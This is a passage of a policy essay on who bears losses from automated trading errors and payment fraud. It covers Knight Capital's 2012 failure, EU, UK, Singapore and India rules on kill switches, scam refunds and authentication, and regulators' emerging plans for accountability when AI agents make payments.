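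The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop the orders. At that morning's average rate, Knight's positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. If losses had stayed in proportion, stopping there would have cost roughly $140,000. Uneven trading and orders already on their way could have made the loss several times higher, but it would still have been a tiny fraction of the $460 million Knight lost.

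### Why liability came too late

Knight's case met all four conditions for liability to discourage accidents, from noticing the loss to being able to change the software. The company had a reason to prevent the error even without a lawsuit. But once the error began, only people could act on that reason, and they didn't understand the problem in time.

An earlier loss hadn't been enough warning either. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders, so it learned little about how the next accident might happen.

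Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty more than 14 months after the failure, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The fine was less than 3% of what the company had already lost, so it can't have given Knight much more reason to be careful. The settlement also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls, which may have been more useful than the fine.

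The market access rule didn't prevent the failure, although it had been in force for over a year. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they were good enough. The department mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the program that sent the orders malfunctioned. The SEC found that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the failure.

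A legal duty to have limits is of little use unless someone tests whether the limits will stop a real failure. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, still lists a lack of reasonable pre-trade limits among its findings in *Market Access Rule*.

Knight's trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. It would be very hard to work out what each investor lost and recover it from Knight.

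### Testing and kill switches in Europe

The EU's main securities trading law, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. Article 17 requires firms that use trading algorithms to test and monitor them and to set limits on their orders. A more detailed regulation, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, explains how:

1. The firm tests the algorithm away from the live market and checks that it works properly with the exchange's systems. A person whom senior management has chosen must approve its release.
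2. The firm first uses the algorithm within set limits, for example on the number of stocks it can trade and the size of its positions.
3. Software checks the price, value and volume of each order, and how many messages the firm is sending. After a set number of repeated trades, it must switch the algorithm off until a designated employee turns it back on.
4. Staff monitor trading as it happens, with automatic alerts that arrive within five seconds of a problem.
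5. In an emergency, the firm can use a kill switch to cancel all of its outstanding orders at once.

A firm that gives customers direct electronic access to the market must keep them within trading and credit limits, as Markets Media's *Market Access Rule* explains.

The kill switch is the best known of these controls, but the automatic cutoff would have helped Knight more. Knight was making almost 1,500 trades a second. If a manager had taken five minutes to decide whether to stop, about 440,000 more trades would have gone through, and cancelling the outstanding orders would not have reversed those trades.

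Britain has its own version of these rules, and a mistake at Citigroup in May 2022 shows the difference between a limit and a warning. A London trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion, and was able to dismiss a pop-up full of warnings. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. In 2024, British regulators fined the firm about £62 million.

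### Britain's refunds for deceived customers

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund many customers who fall for authorized push payment (APP) scams. The scheme makes firms pay for the losses but doesn't prescribe a particular check, so firms decide how to prevent the scams.

Suppose a caller posing as a tax official persuades a bank customer to transfer £5,000. The customer's bank must normally refund the money within five business days, and the bank that received the transfer must pay half the cost. The customer's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100. If it deducts the full £100, the customer gets £4,900 and each bank pays £2,450.

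Making the receiving bank pay a share was the biggest change, because receiving banks had rarely paid before. The receiving bank provides the account the fraudster uses and can see whether many strangers are suddenly sending money there. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Practical insights for consumers and firms* gives this as a reason for the equal split, and reports that receiving firms have paid more than £74 million to sending firms.

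The scheme has several exceptions:

- Banks don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim.
- A bank can refuse a customer who didn't take enough care, for instance by disregarding its warnings. It can't do so if the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves.
- The scheme excludes international payments, payments to crypto exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts and ordinary disputes about goods or services.

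By the end of March 2026, banks had refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). That percentage leaves out claims that the banks judged ineligible. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, used a broader measure of domestic scam losses and found that the refunded share rose from 54% to 65%. The share ranged from 21% to 94% between firms, partly because they record claims differently.

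#### Whether the refunds reduced fraud

In the scheme's first year, the value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Frontier Economics couldn't measure how much of this fall the refund rule caused, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group.

The best evidence that the rule helped is that the firms with the most to lose generally improved the most. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some not at all. One firm said the prospect of paying refunds had led its chief executive to order a review of its fraud controls. The firm then began to hold riskier payments and monitor incoming money more closely.

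Firms with unusually bad results often improve anyway, since part of a bad result may be chance. But the worst firms' rates had been 25 to 40 times as high as the best firms', and chance probably explains little of that gap. Some of the worst firms may have been about to improve their controls for other reasons.

The scheme also costs firms an extra £44–56 million a year for fraud prevention and administration. Subtracting that from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. This estimate is uncertain because some criminals may have switched to scams that the scheme doesn't cover. Losses to international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the refund rule caused that whole increase, and scams that victims are slow to report fell as much as the others, the result would be between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million.

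Frontier Economics still thinks the scheme was worthwhile, because scams would probably have increased without it. That is plausible, but the size of the benefit then depends on how much scams would have increased, which nobody can observe.

There is little sign so far that refunds make customers careless, which is a common objection to them. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of caution, though some banks find this exception hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme. People are unlikely to take more risks because of a refund they have never heard of, so customers could become less careful as more of them learn about it.

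More recently, Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses rose by 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. (By coincidence, this is also the total refunded over 18 months.) The data come from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, which counts losses when a bank closes the claim, so some of these scams happened much earlier. Others fall outside the refund scheme. But the figures cover a later period than the evaluation, so part of the earlier fall may have reversed.

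### Europe's planned refund for fake bank calls

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would give deceived customers a narrower right. *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (Huertas, Schwerdtfeger and Schmidt, 2026) describes a refund specifically for impersonation fraud. If someone impersonates a consumer's bank and persuades the consumer to make a transfer, the bank would have to refund it even though the consumer authorized it. Consumers would have to report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police, and could lose the refund if they were grossly negligent.

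Someone who transferred €5,000 to a fake tax official wouldn't have this right, because the caller didn't pose as the bank. The small firm with the doctored invoice wouldn't have it either, because it isn't a consumer.

These customers might still get their money back if a provider failed to make a required check. Providers would have to monitor payments for fraud and check whether the payee's name matches the account number. A provider that doesn't warn the customer about a mismatch could have to bear the loss, but a customer who pays despite a warning would normally bear it themselves. The name-checking duty would start 27 months after the regulation enters into force, six months later than most of the other rules.

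The EU would therefore make banks pay in full when criminals impersonate them but, for most other deceptions, only when they fail to do a required check. This gives a bank a strong reason to prevent impersonation, but less reason to investigate a suspicious payment once it has done the required checks.

### Singapore's list of duties

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks, wrote it with the country's telecoms regulator. It covers phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a real organization, tricks someone into entering their login on a fake website, and uses the login to take their money. It doesn't cover malware or scams in which victims send the money themselves.

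Banks and phone companies each have a list of duties. When a customer activates a new digital security token, for example, the bank must block high-risk actions for 12 hours. It must also send real-time alerts about outgoing payments and provide a kill switch that lets customers block their own accounts. Since June 2025, banks have also had to watch for phishing attacks that rapidly drain an account. Phone companies must block text messages from unauthorized senders that use a registered organization's name, and filter out known malicious links.

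The framework then assigns the loss in a fixed order. Suppose a fraudster takes S$20,000:

1. If the bank failed in any of its duties, the bank pays the S$20,000.
2. If the bank met its duties but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays.
3. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

This should make disputes cheaper, because it is easier to establish whether the bank sent an alert than whether it was careful enough. It also puts some of the cost on phone companies, which can stop a fraudulent text before the customer sees it. British phone companies don't share the cost of refunds with banks, and UK Finance is asking for stronger duties on telecoms and technology companies.

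The disadvantage is that a firm can limit its liability by doing exactly what the list requires. If criminals find a method that avoids every check, customers will bear the losses until regulators update the list. A British bank has to share the cost of a new kind of APP scam from the first victim, so it has a reason to look for a solution before anyone tells it to.

The framework's effect is hard to estimate because Singapore introduced other anti-scam measures around the same time. National scam totals also include many payments that victims made themselves, which the framework does not cover.

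### India's compulsory second factor

The Reserve Bank of India issued revised authentication directions on 25 September 2025, effective 1 April 2026. They require at least two factors for domestic digital payments unless an exemption applies. Except for in-person card payments, one factor must be specific to the transaction, such as a one-time code. Banks may add checks to risky payments, but they can't drop the second factor just because a payment looks safe.

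An issuer that doesn't comply must compensate the customer in full for any resulting loss. A bank that lets a ₹20,000 payment through without the required second factor can't avoid this by arguing that the customer was careless. If the payment did comply, separate rules on customer liability determine who bears the loss.

The directions are similar to PSD2's rule that a customer doesn't pay for fraud when the bank fails to require strong authentication. But India has no equivalent of Europe's transaction risk analysis exemption, though it exempts some categories, including small contactless payments and some recurring payments under a mandate the customer has already authenticated. Of these categories, standing mandates would best suit an AI agent.

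Since 1 October 2026, Indian issuers have also had to be able to verify an additional factor for cross-border online card payments when a foreign merchant or its bank requests one.

The effect of the new directions will be difficult to measure, even with more data. India already required a second factor for most digital payments, so comparing fraud before and after April 2026 would mainly show the effect of the newer details.

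### What regulators have proposed for AI agents

In Britain, existing law already applies to financial firms that use AI agents or accept instructions from them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises these firms, published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026). A firm and its senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules even if another company supplied the AI system, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). A company that moves customers' money may also need a licence, even if it calls itself a technology provider.

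The FCA expects banks to prepare for customers who use agents. Banks need a way to tell that they are dealing with an agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. They also have to consider whether to accept its payments, and what they might owe if they do. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA has since published examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits.

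These expectations explain how firms should apply current law. They don't determine who would refund the £800 that an agent sent to a fraudster.

In October 2026, the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). A prior check would cover identity and delegated authority by establishing whose agent is making the payment and whether it has permission. Accountability is closer to liability. The FCA also plans a "policy sprint" on agents with companies and policymakers.

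The plan follows an FCA review of AI in retail finance by Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the regulator. The review recommended a trusted framework for agents that can eventually act within agreed boundaries, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* reports that the FCA is also working with the Treasury to assess whether payment law needs to change.

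British officials have gone further in speeches, which are not binding. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive said that AI was developing faster than traditional regulation (Rathi, 2026). Days later, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that involving a human in every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic, according to *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Another law firm, Burges Salmon, reports that the Bank has also raised the need for kill switches to protect markets from systemic harm. As in the Knight case, a kill switch would work much better if software could trigger it.

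The law firm Pinsent Masons predicts that new British rules might divide authorization into two stages. For an agent with a budget of £100 a month, the first stage would establish whether the customer really approved that budget, and the second whether each payment stayed within it. The AI company might be partly responsible for keeping payments within the budget. A signed agent mandate could supply evidence for both stages. The FCA hasn't adopted this approach.

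The European Banking Authority's most important opportunity will be the new authentication standards it must write under the EU's Payment Services Regulation. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft on agent identity and authority is only a consultation.

Singapore has produced more specific guidance. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on proposed guidelines for how financial firms manage AI risks, including those from agents. In January 2026, the country's telecoms and media regulator published a voluntary framework for agents in any industry. The framework recommends limiting what agents can access and requiring human approval at important points.

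PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) finds that officials in different parts of the world are raising the same two problems: how to keep institutions accountable for their own agents, and how institutions can know whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

In response to a 2025 consultation, UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks, argued that premature rules could slow the development of useful products, and that any new requirements should address specific uncertainties. This is a good argument against prescribing a particular kind of agent credential while companies are still testing several. It is a weaker argument against deciding who refunds a customer whose agent a fraudster has deceived, because that decision depends much less on the technology. Some American banks are already blocking agents while they wait for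 that decision.
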